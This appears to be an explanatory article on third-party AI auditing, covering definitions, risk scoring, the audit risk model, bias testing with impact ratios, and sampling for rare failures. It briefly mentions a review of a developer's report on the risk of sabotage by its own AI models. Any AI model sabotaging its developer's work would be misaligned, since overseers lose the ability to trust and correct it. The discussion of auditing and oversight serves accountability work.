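# Third-party AI auditing and assurance

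## What is a third-party AI audit, and what is it for?

A third-party AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by a body independent of that company. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and reports a conclusion to people who cannot check for themselves. The subject can be as narrow as whether a hiring tool scores men and women differently, or as broad as the safety practices of a whole frontier developer, a company that builds general-purpose AI at or near the highest level of capability. The related term "assurance" means justified confidence in a claim, or the work that produces that confidence, though accountants use it more narrowly.

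### Three parties and four requirements

The basic structure of a third-party AI audit comes from accounting. *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes assurance work as involving three separate parties. The auditee is responsible for the system and for its own claims about the system. The auditor examines the system. The intended users, who may be customers, regulators, insurers or the public, rely on the auditor's report. At least one user must be someone other than the people responsible for the system, but that user can belong to the same company. ICAEW accepts a report to the board on management's work, because the board and the managers have different responsibilities.

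An audit also needs a subject, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Different people must be able to measure the subject in roughly the same way. "Does this model refuse requests for malware as often as its maker says?" might meet that requirement, but "is this model good for society?" does not. The criteria are the rules, standards or company commitments against which the auditor judges the evidence. ICAEW says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Their relevance depends on who will read the report, which is why ICAEW tells its members to turn down work if they cannot picture even a typical user. For example, an employer buying a hiring tool wants to know about unfair rejections, while an insurer looking at the same tool wants to know how often it will lead to a lawsuit and how much each lawsuit will cost.

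A benchmark score can be evidence in an audit, but it is not an audit by itself. Suppose a developer announces that its model answered 62 per cent of the questions on a virology test. That may be a good measurement, but nobody has said what score would be worrying or drawn a conclusion that a customer or regulator could use. The score would become part of an audit if the developer had a written rule that any model scoring above 50 per cent must have extra safeguards before release, and an outside body confirmed that the score belongs to the model on sale, checked that the safeguards exist and work, and told users whether the company kept its rule. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties organisation, recommends that evaluators fix the acceptable range before they run a test. Otherwise they can choose a threshold to suit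 the result.

### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

People in the field use these words loosely, and Bogen warns that this leads them to expect different things from the same exercise. In "red-teaming", for example, testers attack a system to make it misbehave. Some organisations do this to discover harms that nobody foresaw, which requires a wide mix of testers who are free to choose their own approach. Others do it to find out whether a particular safeguard holds, which requires specialists and a fixed protocol.

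*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four terms. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses properties of an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers both verification and evaluation. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence to provide assurance that information is accurate, that a company meets the applicable standards, or both.

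The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines the terms a little differently. Its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term and defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria. The agency reserves "audit" for independent work and treats it as broader than a conformity assessment, which only demonstrates that something fulfils specified requirements. Under this definition, an auditor may verify a company's claims or judge whether the system deserves trust regardless of those claims.

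That second option matters because companies choose their own claims. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor can verify without learning anything useful. They therefore want auditors of frontier developers to verify the company's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards, including informal best practice. Their definition also requires access to non-public information, a stricter condition than NTIA's.

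### First, second and third party

The terms first-, second- and third-party audit predate AI auditing. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an international standard, defines a first-party audit as one that an organisation carries out on itself or has someone carry out on its behalf. A second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer checking a supplier. A third-party audit is done by an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body or a government regulator.

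Writers on AI disagree about whether an audit is third-party when the developer chooses and pays an outside firm to do it, a very common arrangement. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, count an audit as third-party when an "ostensibly independent" body becomes involved specifically to conduct it. Their example is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged to assess the human-rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes such contractors as second-party auditors and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired firm an "external" auditor and uses "third party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company did not hire. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which itself audits online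 platforms without a contract, also prefers the narrow usage. It fears that paid auditors who choose their own standards will produce "audit-washing", meaning favourable reports with little substance.

The fear is reasonable, but the narrow definition limits what an audit can examine. An auditor with no contract can usually test only what the public can reach, and much of the risk from a frontier developer lies in models, records and decisions that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues also use the wider definition, and they treat payment by the auditee as a threat to independence that needs managing. Raji and colleagues admit that the labels are unsettled and advise readers to look at the arrangement itself. Two audits called "third-party" can differ in who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor could see, and whether the company could stop publication.

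### Why users need someone else to look

The case for auditing rests on information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a transaction knows much more than the other. A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which results it left out. A hospital or bank considering the model knows mostly what the developer has chosen to publish, and the developer benefits from giving a favourable account. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that compete on capability and speed while judging for themselves whether their products are too risky to release. They also describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early.

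Greater openness would help, but requiring companies to publish everything has two problems. First, some of the material is rightly confidential because it would reveal trade secrets or personal data, or help an attacker. A detailed account of how a safeguard works also shows how to defeat it, and developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats for that reason. Second, most readers could not interpret the material, and the volume can overwhelm even experts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He said auditors chiefly need access to people.

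An auditor avoids both difficulties by reading the confidential material under a duty of secrecy and publishing only a conclusion. This could change how the market works as well as what individual buyers know. Brundage and colleagues argue that without some such check, customers cannot distinguish a careful developer that pays for safety work from a careless one that makes the same claims at lower cost. The market then rewards the developer that spends less on safety, which economists call adverse selection.

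Third-party auditing moves the need for trust from the developer to the auditor, and an auditor who depends on the developer for fees may come to share the developer's interest in a favourable result. Financial auditing offers many warnings, including Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in scandal after their auditors failed to catch the problem. Proposals for AI auditing have generally recognised this risk. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for government, civil society and others to hold auditors to account, and Brundage and colleagues want a public-interest body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many in the latter group work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they too have a stake in how auditors are overseen.

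### What an audit is meant to do

The most direct purpose of a third-party audit is to find faults before they hurt anyone. Outsiders bring different expertise and have less reason to share a company's assumptions. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before launch.

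Companies often leave no public record of acting on what outside evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, reviews 449 evaluation reports on frontier models from March 2023 to August 2026. It identifies 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 per cent, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and tied to the finding. The count is limited because most of the reports were evaluations rather than full audits, and because the method cannot distinguish a company that quietly repaired a fault from one that ignored it. Customers cannot tell them apart either, since they too have only the public record. Finding a fault therefore does little for customers unless someone has to respond to the report and someone checks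 the repair.

Audits should also help people decide what to buy and what to insure. Few organisations can investigate a frontier model themselves, but one credible report can serve many of them. Some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether because they have no good way to estimate them. Audits could give insurers comparable information about different developers, which they could use to set prices.

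A third use of an audit is as legal evidence. Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in developing or deploying frontier AI, so a company may have to defend a sensible decision years later, after an accident. An audit gives the company a dated, independent record that it followed recognised practice, though the same record can count against it if it ignored a warning. This is also the use that can most easily benefit the wrong people. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than the public.

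Finally, an auditor who works with several developers sees which methods work and can share them with the others where confidentiality allows. This works best if most developers take part. If only the conscientious ones do, they bear the burden of being audited while the riskiest companies go unexamined.

These purposes require different kinds of audit. A buyer comparing two products may be content with a modest, standardised check, while a government that suspects deliberate deception needs a much deeper and more expensive audit. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, so that users can see how much the auditors took on trust.

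### From bias studies to frontier developers

Uninvited outsiders carried out the earliest well-known audits of AI. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of software that American courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, considers it one of the audits that were pivotal in rallying campaigners. Two years later the Gender Shades study showed that commercial software for analysing faces made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues point out that a US government agency had regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and so had missed that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

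Companies then began to commission their own audits. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting of that audit as an example of what can happen when the audited company controls publication. Auditing grew faster than agreement on how to do it. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of AI Now, said in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point" and called it largely an aspiration.

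In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed giving outside auditors privileged access to AI developers so that they could check the companies' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. Brundage and colleagues judged that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. They did count a review by the evaluation group METR among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. METR had examined a report by the AI developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

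Interest in third-party audits rose sharply in 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko noted, however, that the field still had no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. In early December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

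## How does an auditor estimate inherent risk?

An outside auditor cannot test everything, so the auditor first estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. This is an estimate of inherent risk, the risk a system would pose if the company had no controls. A control is any technical or organisational measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe.

### Triage

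Holistic AI, a London company that sells AI audits, calls this first stage triage and follows it with three others. In triage, the auditor documents the system and rates its risk on a scale from low to high. In assessment, the auditor examines how the system behaves and how the company runs it. Mitigation means making changes that lower the risk. In assurance, the auditor declares that the system conforms to a standard, sometimes on condition that the company finishes outstanding repairs. *Towards algorithm auditing* (2024), which Holistic AI's founders, Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, wrote with colleagues, replaces triage with "development", the building and documenting of the system, and keeps the other three stages.

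Triage produces a plain description of what the system does, what type of AI it uses, who operates it and whose lives it affects. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) suggests gathering this through a questionnaire or interviews with the company's staff. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, adds a check on the quality of the company's documentation. An auditor already has reason for concern if a vendor cannot say where its training data came from.

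The auditor then considers five types of risk:

- Bias: does the system treat people unfairly because of the group they belong to?
- Robustness: does it fail in unfamiliar conditions or under attack?
- Privacy: does it leak personal data, or collect more than it needs?
- Explainability: can users and developers understand its outputs?
- Efficacy: does it do the job it is meant to do?

Koshiyama and Kazim's papers list only the first four and treat performance as part of robustness. They also warn that the types interact. For example, deleting records of applicants' ethnicity protects their privacy but makes bias harder to measure.

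An auditor can quickly set the overall risk level by sector, for example by treating everything in healthcare as high-risk. Koshiyama and colleagues object that this would rate a simple chatbot for booking medical appointments as high-risk and could make it too expensive to run. Rating a system by its use avoids that problem, but they doubt that it captures unintended consequences. Many auditors and risk managers therefore also score each possible harm separately.

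### Scoring a résumé-screening tool

Suppose an employer wants to use a résumé-screening tool on 10,000 job applicants. The vendor trained the tool on the employer's past hiring decisions. It scores each résumé and sends the highest-scoring ones to recruiters. The recruiters are the users, and the people affected are the applicants, most of whom will never learn why the tool rejected them. The auditor rates each harm from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, then multiplies the two ratings. The example and scales are invented, but the method is common.

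| Rating | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very unlikely | Trivial inconvenience |
| 2 | Unlikely | Minor harm, easily put right |
| 3 | Possible | Moderate harm |
| 4 | Likely | Serious harm, such as unfairly losing the chance of a job |
| 5 | Almost certain | Death or comparable harm |

The auditor gives bias a 4 for likelihood because a tool trained on past decisions can learn the prejudice in them, and Amazon has already scrapped an AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women. Severity is also 4, because people could lose work they deserved and the tool would repeat the same mistake across thousands of résumés. The inherent risk of bias is therefore 4 × 4 = 16 out of 25. The auditor may revise this score after testing, and good controls may reduce the risk.

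What to leave out of an inherent risk score is not always obvious. Holistic AI counts removing bias from training data as mitigation. If the vendor did this before it built the tool, the auditor has to imagine a version of the tool trained on the original data, and that version may never have existed. Two competent auditors could imagine it differently, so the auditor should record which measures the score leaves out.

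### Why the score is unreliable

The ratings are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a method for assessing AI harms, defends ordinal scales by arguing that there may be no meaningful way to measure the distance between a psychological harm and a financial one. This is a good argument for ranking harms and against multiplying the ranks.

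Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a very unlikely death (1 × 5) the same score as an almost certain inconvenience (5 × 1). The order of two risks can also depend on the numbers assigned to each level of the scale. A harm with likelihood 2 and severity 5 scores 10, while one with likelihood 4 and severity 3 scores 12, so the second looks worse. If the five severity levels are instead numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order, the scores become 32 and 16, and the first harm looks twice as bad as the second.

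*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 such problems. One is risk inversion, where the smaller of two risks gets the higher score. It can occur even when each rating stands for a definite range. Suppose likelihood 3 means a chance of 1 to 10 per cent, likelihood 4 means 10 to 50 per cent, and severity 3 means a loss of between £100,000 and £1 million. A fault with a 9 per cent chance of costing £900,000 scores 9 (3 × 3), and its expected cost is £81,000. A fault with an 11 per cent chance of costing £110,000 scores 12 (4 × 3), but its expected cost is £12,100. An auditor who followed the scores would look at the second fault first, even though the other's expected cost is nearly seven times as high.

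Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes a partial step in that direction by tying each likelihood level to a range of odds, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with each level ten times as likely as the one below. This makes a rating easier to challenge, because a critic can ask why the auditor chose those odds.

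An auditor may have no good way to estimate the inherent risk of a new kind of harm. Hiring tools have a track record, but there are no past cases to count for a disaster that AI has never caused. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a framework for audits inside companies, advises drawing on known problems with similar models, which helps only if similar models exist. The auditor can also ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts but cautioned that they were specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters. People who volunteer for such surveys may also be more worried than their colleagues. A third option is to assume the worst. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores the reliability of AI tests, starts every possible failure at a likelihood of 1.0 and lowers it only when the test's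 makers have acted to reduce it. This rule is cautious, but because every failure starts out equally likely, the starting values don't help an auditor decide which to prioritize.

Adding more factors does not solve the problem either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by combining frequency, duration, speed of onset, detectability and predictability. The reviewers gave the developer zero for how precisely it defined its method, because it did not explain how it scored each factor. Detectability also depends partly on what monitoring the company has installed, so the score includes the effect of a control. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own scoring system, found no established way to combine likelihood and impact into a reproducible score for AI.

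The résumé tool's bias score of 16 is still a good reason to test for bias early and thoroughly. But the score is not a measurement, so the bias risk is not necessarily twice as serious as a privacy risk that scored 8.

### The accountant's meaning of inherent risk

Accountants use the term "inherent risk" differently. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its auditing standard *AS 1101* defines inherent risk as how susceptible a statement in the accounts is to a material misstatement, before considering any related controls. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

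In risk management, inherent risk concerns harm, while in financial auditing it concerns whether what a company reports is true. One can be high when the other is low. If a vendor openly admits that its face-recognition system often misidentifies dark-skinned women, the system is harmful but the vendor's statement about it is accurate. A vendor that exaggerates the accuracy of a harmless spelling checker creates a high risk of misstatement but little risk of harm.

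*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large online platforms and search engines, defines inherent risk as the risk of non-compliance that comes from the nature, design and use of the service, its context, or the legal obligation itself. This is closer to the accountant's meaning, since the auditor is asking whether the company has met its obligations. But many of those obligations concern harm, so the auditor has to consider harm as well. Anyone reading "high inherent risk" in an AI audit should check which meaning the auditor intended.

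### The audit risk model

Accountants use their version of inherent risk to decide how much testing to do. The usual formula is:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- AR, audit risk, is the risk that the auditor approves a statement that is materially wrong.
- IR, inherent risk, is the chance that the statement would be materially wrong if the company had no relevant controls.
- CR, control risk, is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error in time.
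- DR, detection risk, is the chance that the auditor's own tests also miss it.

The auditor assesses inherent risk and control risk but cannot change them during the audit. The auditor can reduce detection risk by testing more or testing better.

Suppose the résumé tool's vendor claims that a recruiter reads every résumé the tool rejects. The auditor decides that this would be materially wrong if at least 5 per cent of the rejected résumés went unread. Recruiters are busy and there are thousands of rejections, so the auditor sets IR at 0.8. The employer produces a monthly report that should reveal unread résumés, and the auditor thinks it would do so about half the time, so CR is 0.5. If the auditor will accept an audit risk of 0.05, then:

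DR = 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

The auditor's tests may therefore have at most a one-in-eight chance of missing the problem. A random sample of 41 résumés would be enough, if the records of who read each one are accurate. If 5 per cent of the résumés went unread, a sample of that size would include none of them about 12 per cent of the time (0.95⁴¹ ≈ 0.12). Without the monthly report, CR would be 1, the permitted detection risk would fall to 0.0625, and the auditor would need 55 records.

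The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on sampling, gives a longer version of the formula that splits detection risk in two. It warns that the model is not meant to be a mathematical formula covering every factor. *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984) describes a problem with the arithmetic as well. The formula gives the probability, before the audit starts, that an error exists and everyone misses it. Users want to know how likely it is that an error exists after an audit has found none.

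Imagine 1,000 audits like the one above. In 800 of them the claim is wrong. The monthly report exposes 400 of these errors, the auditor's tests expose another 350, and 50 escape. In the other 200 audits the claim was true all along. An auditor who has found no error, and has seen none in the monthly reports, must be in one of the 50 or one of the 200. The chance that the claim is wrong is therefore 50 in 250, or 20 per cent, which is four times the target. Leslie's formula gives the same answer:

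AR ÷ (AR + 1 − IR) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.20

To bring this down to 5 per cent, the auditor would need a detection risk of about 0.026, which means checking 71 records instead of 41. If the control prevents errors, for example by blocking a rejection until someone has opened the résumé, the chance of an error before testing is only 0.4, and checking 41 records leaves a final risk of about 7.7 per cent. Leslie's correction matters most when inherent risk is high, which is also when users most need the audit.

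### What carries over to AI

The reasoning behind the model carries over well. An auditor should look harder where errors are more likely and where the company's own checks are weak. For platform audits, the European regulation requires the auditor to analyse inherent, control and detection risks for every obligation under audit before starting any tests. For a chatbot built on a large language model, the auditor should first examine the company's controls and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are.

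The numbers carry over less well to AI audits. The recruiter example works because its records can be counted. An auditor cannot draw a representative sample to test a claim that a chatbot will never help anyone write malware, because users can phrase requests in endless ways and no complete list of them exists. The company may also update the system during the audit or personalise its behaviour for different users. Financial auditors can usually express materiality in money, but there is no common unit for unfair rejections, privacy breaches and dangerous advice. Even accountants do not always put a number on inherent risk. The Tennessee Society of CPAs' *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* explains that the US standard SAS 145 places it on a spectrum and calls risks near the top "significant".

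Multiplying the risks can also give too low a result if the auditor estimates each one separately. A company that rushes its releases will probably make more mistakes and run worse checks, so the two failures are likely to occur together. The model also measures only the chance that the auditor is wrong. A system could be very dangerous even if the auditor is almost certain that the developer has described it accurately.

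### How the estimate sets the scope

The risk level affects how much of the system an auditor gets to see. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest a checklist for low risks and full access to the system's internal details for medium to high risks. For risks in between, the auditor can run the system without seeing how it works inside. An earlier paper, *Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven, 2022), gives recruitment as a typical case for the third of seven levels of access. At that level, the auditor can run the model on real data but cannot compare its predictions with what happened later. For the résumé tool, the auditor could see whether men and women pass at the same rate, but not whether the tool is rejecting people who would have done the job well.

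If an auditor using this approach wrongly rates a system as low-risk, the resulting checklist is unlikely to reveal the mistake. The European regulation partly addresses this by requiring the auditor to update the risk analysis whenever new evidence materially changes it.

The estimate also affects what the auditor measures. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that displays candidates over several pages, with recruiters far more likely to contact people on the first page. An auditor who had identified the page order as a risk would check who appears on that page, while one who knew only that the tool "selects" candidates might compare how many men and women it lists overall.

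Companies have a say in what an audit covers, and they usually know their own systems best. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek, an accountant at the audit-software company Caseware, describes a "scope negotiation" before the examination, in which the vendor considers its own risks and what it is trying to prevent. This later helps determine the criteria. She describes the negotiation as a normal part of preparation, and it often is. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also consults an organisation before agreeing the scope of an audit, according to its *A guide to AI audits*.

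But a company can use this stage to keep its worst problems out of the audit. The résumé tool's vendor could ask the auditor to examine bias by sex but not by age or disability, or to check the scores but not the order in which recruiters see applicants. The auditor could then write a favourable report without saying anything false. Raji and colleagues warn that companies selling AI hiring tools have used even well-executed audits to disguise deeper failures.

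An auditor who resists pressure from a client may lose the job. Lam and colleagues, who carry out such audits themselves, say that little stops auditors from winning clients by making their audits easy to pass. Companies can then shop around for a favourable opinion.

The European regulation limits this bargaining. The law determines which obligations the auditor must examine, and the platform may not influence the choice of methods. The auditor must attach its agreement with the platform and a risk analysis to the report, so readers can compare what the auditor considered risky with what it tested. The platform still has much influence over the pass mark, because the auditor must base the criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor itself. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor has reservations about, the regulation calls for a conclusion of "positive with comments".

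## How does an auditor verify what a company says about its system?

An auditor can verify a claim only if evidence could prove it wrong. "Our tool is fair" is too vague to test, because a vendor and a rejected applicant can mean different things by "fair". The auditor replaces it with narrower claims, decides how to test each one, and writes down what would count as failure before looking at any results.

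### Turning a claim into tests

Suppose the vendor says its résumé-screening tool treats women fairly. An auditor could break that claim into four statements. The figures are hypothetical, except for the 0.8 benchmark.

| Statement | Procedure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The tool selects women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men | Recalculate both rates from last year's decisions | A ratio below 0.8 |
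| An applicant's sex does not affect the score | Submit 2,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the first name | Scores differ by more than two points in over 1 per cent of pairs |
| The vendor tested this version for bias before release | Read the test report and re-run the test | No report, a report on another version, or a result that the auditor cannot reproduce |
| Someone at the vendor can stop a release because of bias | Read the policy, then interview that person and the engineers | Nobody has the authority, or managers have overruled the person who has it |

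The tool could pass any one of these tests and fail the other three. Lam and colleagues call this kind of examination a criterion audit. An auditor must be able to reach an unambiguous opinion on each criterion from evidence obtainable during the audit, and a system complies only if it meets all of the criteria.

Even a simple statement involves choices that can change the result. "Selects" could mean that the tool passes a résumé to a recruiter, that the applicant gets an interview, or that the employer hires someone. Lam and colleagues require the company to justify its definition and any cut-off score, list the settings that customers can change, and say which of them it used in the test. Otherwise a vendor could measure bias at a cut-off that nearly everyone passes, then sell the tool to employers who use a strict one.

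### Collecting the evidence

In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the company submits documents and the auditor forms a preliminary view of whether they satisfy the criteria. The auditor then checks whether the documents are true, for example by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. Without that check, a well-written test report could satisfy a criterion even if nobody had run the test.

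An auditor can combine four procedures:

- Inspecting documents reveals what the company decided and recorded, though staff may not have followed it.
- Interviews reveal how people actually work, especially if the auditor questions engineers and managers separately.
- Re-running the company's own test, with the same data and settings, confirms the result that the company reported. It also repeats any flaw in the data.
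- New tests, on data that the auditor chose, can find problems that the company never looked for. They cost more and require more expertise.

Suppose the vendor reports that women pass at 91 per cent of the men's rate, and the auditor gets the same figure from the same file. The vendor has reported its result accurately. But if the file contains only applications for office jobs, the auditor needs new data to learn what happens to people who apply for warehouse work.

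Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the auditor judges the quality of the company's own testing. Their criteria for hiring tools use indirect verification, which is cheaper for a company with dozens of systems and its own audit team. However, they accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

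*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) sets out a framework from Carnegie Mellon University that relies heavily on interviews. The auditor interviews people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, the staff who put the system into service, its users, and the people it affects. The questions cover the system's history, from the decision to build it to monitoring after launch. The auditor also collects data, code, models and documents.

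The auditor then grades each topic on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", giving one grade for the process and another for the outcome. One topic is whether the system fits how the organisation works. A team earns a high process grade by studying how staff do the job now and getting agreement to any changes, but it earns a high outcome grade only if the system suits the work.

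These grades contribute to an overall rating, and one of the four possible ratings is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". A company therefore cannot get a good rating by withholding evidence. Financial auditors have a similar option, the disclaimer of opinion, in which they explain why they are not giving an opinion.

### Evidence for the two frameworks

There is little evidence yet that either framework makes AI systems safer or fairer. Lam and colleagues derived their criteria from New York City's law on hiring tools and from their own experience of testing for bias. They first tried the criteria on public information about hiring systems, and their company, BABL AI, has used the framework in paid audits since 2022. This is good evidence that auditors can carry out the procedure, but they do not report a comparison that would show whether it catches bias that other methods miss.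 They also warn that the criteria may not suit tools built in ways they did not foresee, and that companies could study the criteria to game them.

Kim and colleagues tried their framework on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private company's retired tool for labelling business documents, and the other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on the document tool and seven involved with the housing tool. They drew on the first interviews to write the grading scale, then used the scale on the document tool and filled gaps in their questions before moving to the public agency.

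The interviews revealed that the private company's leaders had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted figures on what the model was doing for people but had no way to get them.

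Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts they found through their professional networks and referrals. The experts watched a ten-minute presentation and mostly thought the framework was sound and usable, but none had tried it. One said it was less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another found it too high-level.

The trials' biggest gap is that the researchers, who were testing their own framework, did not collect evidence of outcomes, such as the data behind each system or how well its model performed. The trials therefore show little about how well an auditor could grade outcomes. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a true test of effectiveness would need a randomised study that follows organisations over time. A Carnegie Mellon centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells audit and assurance services, helped fund the research.

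### What an impact ratio can establish

The first statement in the table requires a calculation. Suppose 6,000 men and 4,000 women applied last year, and the tool selected 1,200 of the men and 600 of the women.

- Selection rate for men: 1,200 ÷ 6,000 = 20 per cent
- Selection rate for women: 600 ÷ 4,000 = 15 per cent
- Impact ratio: 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75

The ratio is below the four-fifths benchmark, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The tool would have had to select 40 more women to reach 0.8.

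If the question is only what happened to these 10,000 people, the answer is exactly 0.75. But an employer usually wants to know how the tool will treat future applicants, and a different 10,000 would have produced a slightly different ratio. The auditor can estimate this uncertainty with a standard error, which for the logarithm of the ratio is:

SE = √[(1 − 0.15) ÷ 600 + (1 − 0.20) ÷ 1,200] ≈ 0.046

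The 95 per cent confidence interval is then 0.75 × e^(±1.96 × 0.046), or about 0.69 to 0.82, which includes values both below and above 0.8. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times with new applicants, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the tool's long-run ratio.

The auditor can report that the tool selected women at three-quarters of the men's rate. Chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, because a gap this large would appear less than once in a billion samples if the tool's long-run rates were equal. But the auditor cannot claim that the tool meets the four-fifths benchmark, or claim with 95 per cent confidence that its long-run ratio is below four-fifths.

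The auditor also cannot conclude from these figures alone that the tool marks women down for being women. Suppose the applications were for two jobs, and the tool selected 30 per cent of applicants for one and 10 per cent for the other, regardless of sex. If 3,000 men and 1,000 women applied for the first job, and 3,000 men and 3,000 women applied for the second, the tool would select 1,200 men and 600 women. The overall selection rate would be 15 per cent for women and 20 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.75, even though men and women had the same chance within each job. The auditor has to break down the figures before suggesting a cause, and whether the gap is unlawful is a question for lawyers and courts.

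The verdict can also depend on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. These figures are too weak to overturn a presumption in either direction, so the vendor avoids an adverse finding if the auditor presumes that the tool complies, and fails if the auditor presumes that it does not.

Presuming compliance also rewards a vendor for handing over less data. With a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would stretch from about 0.57 to 0.995, and the auditor could barely rule out equal treatment. With twice as many, it would run from 0.704 to 0.799, with its upper end just below the benchmark. A rule that only requires a "statistically significant" audit does not solve this, because a significant result can only reject the starting presumption, and failing to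 find a significant breach does not prove compliance.

Lam and colleagues handle borderline cases sensibly. Their criteria require the company to explain any ratio below 0.8 and to report the uncertainty around it. The résumé tool's vendor would have to explain why women do worse, even though the interval extends above 0.8.

### Failures too rare to find

A selection rate is fairly easy to estimate because selections are common, but many of the most important claims concern failures that should almost never happen. Suppose a company says that its chatbot does not reveal one customer's personal data to another. The auditor runs 3,000 independent trials and finds no leaks.

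If the chatbot leaks data in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no leaks in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. An auditor who sees no leaks can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives about the same limit.

If people use the chatbot a million times a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent allows about 1,000 leaks a day. A chatbot that leaked 500 times a day would still have a 22 per cent chance of passing the auditor's test. To bring the upper limit down to one leak a day, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

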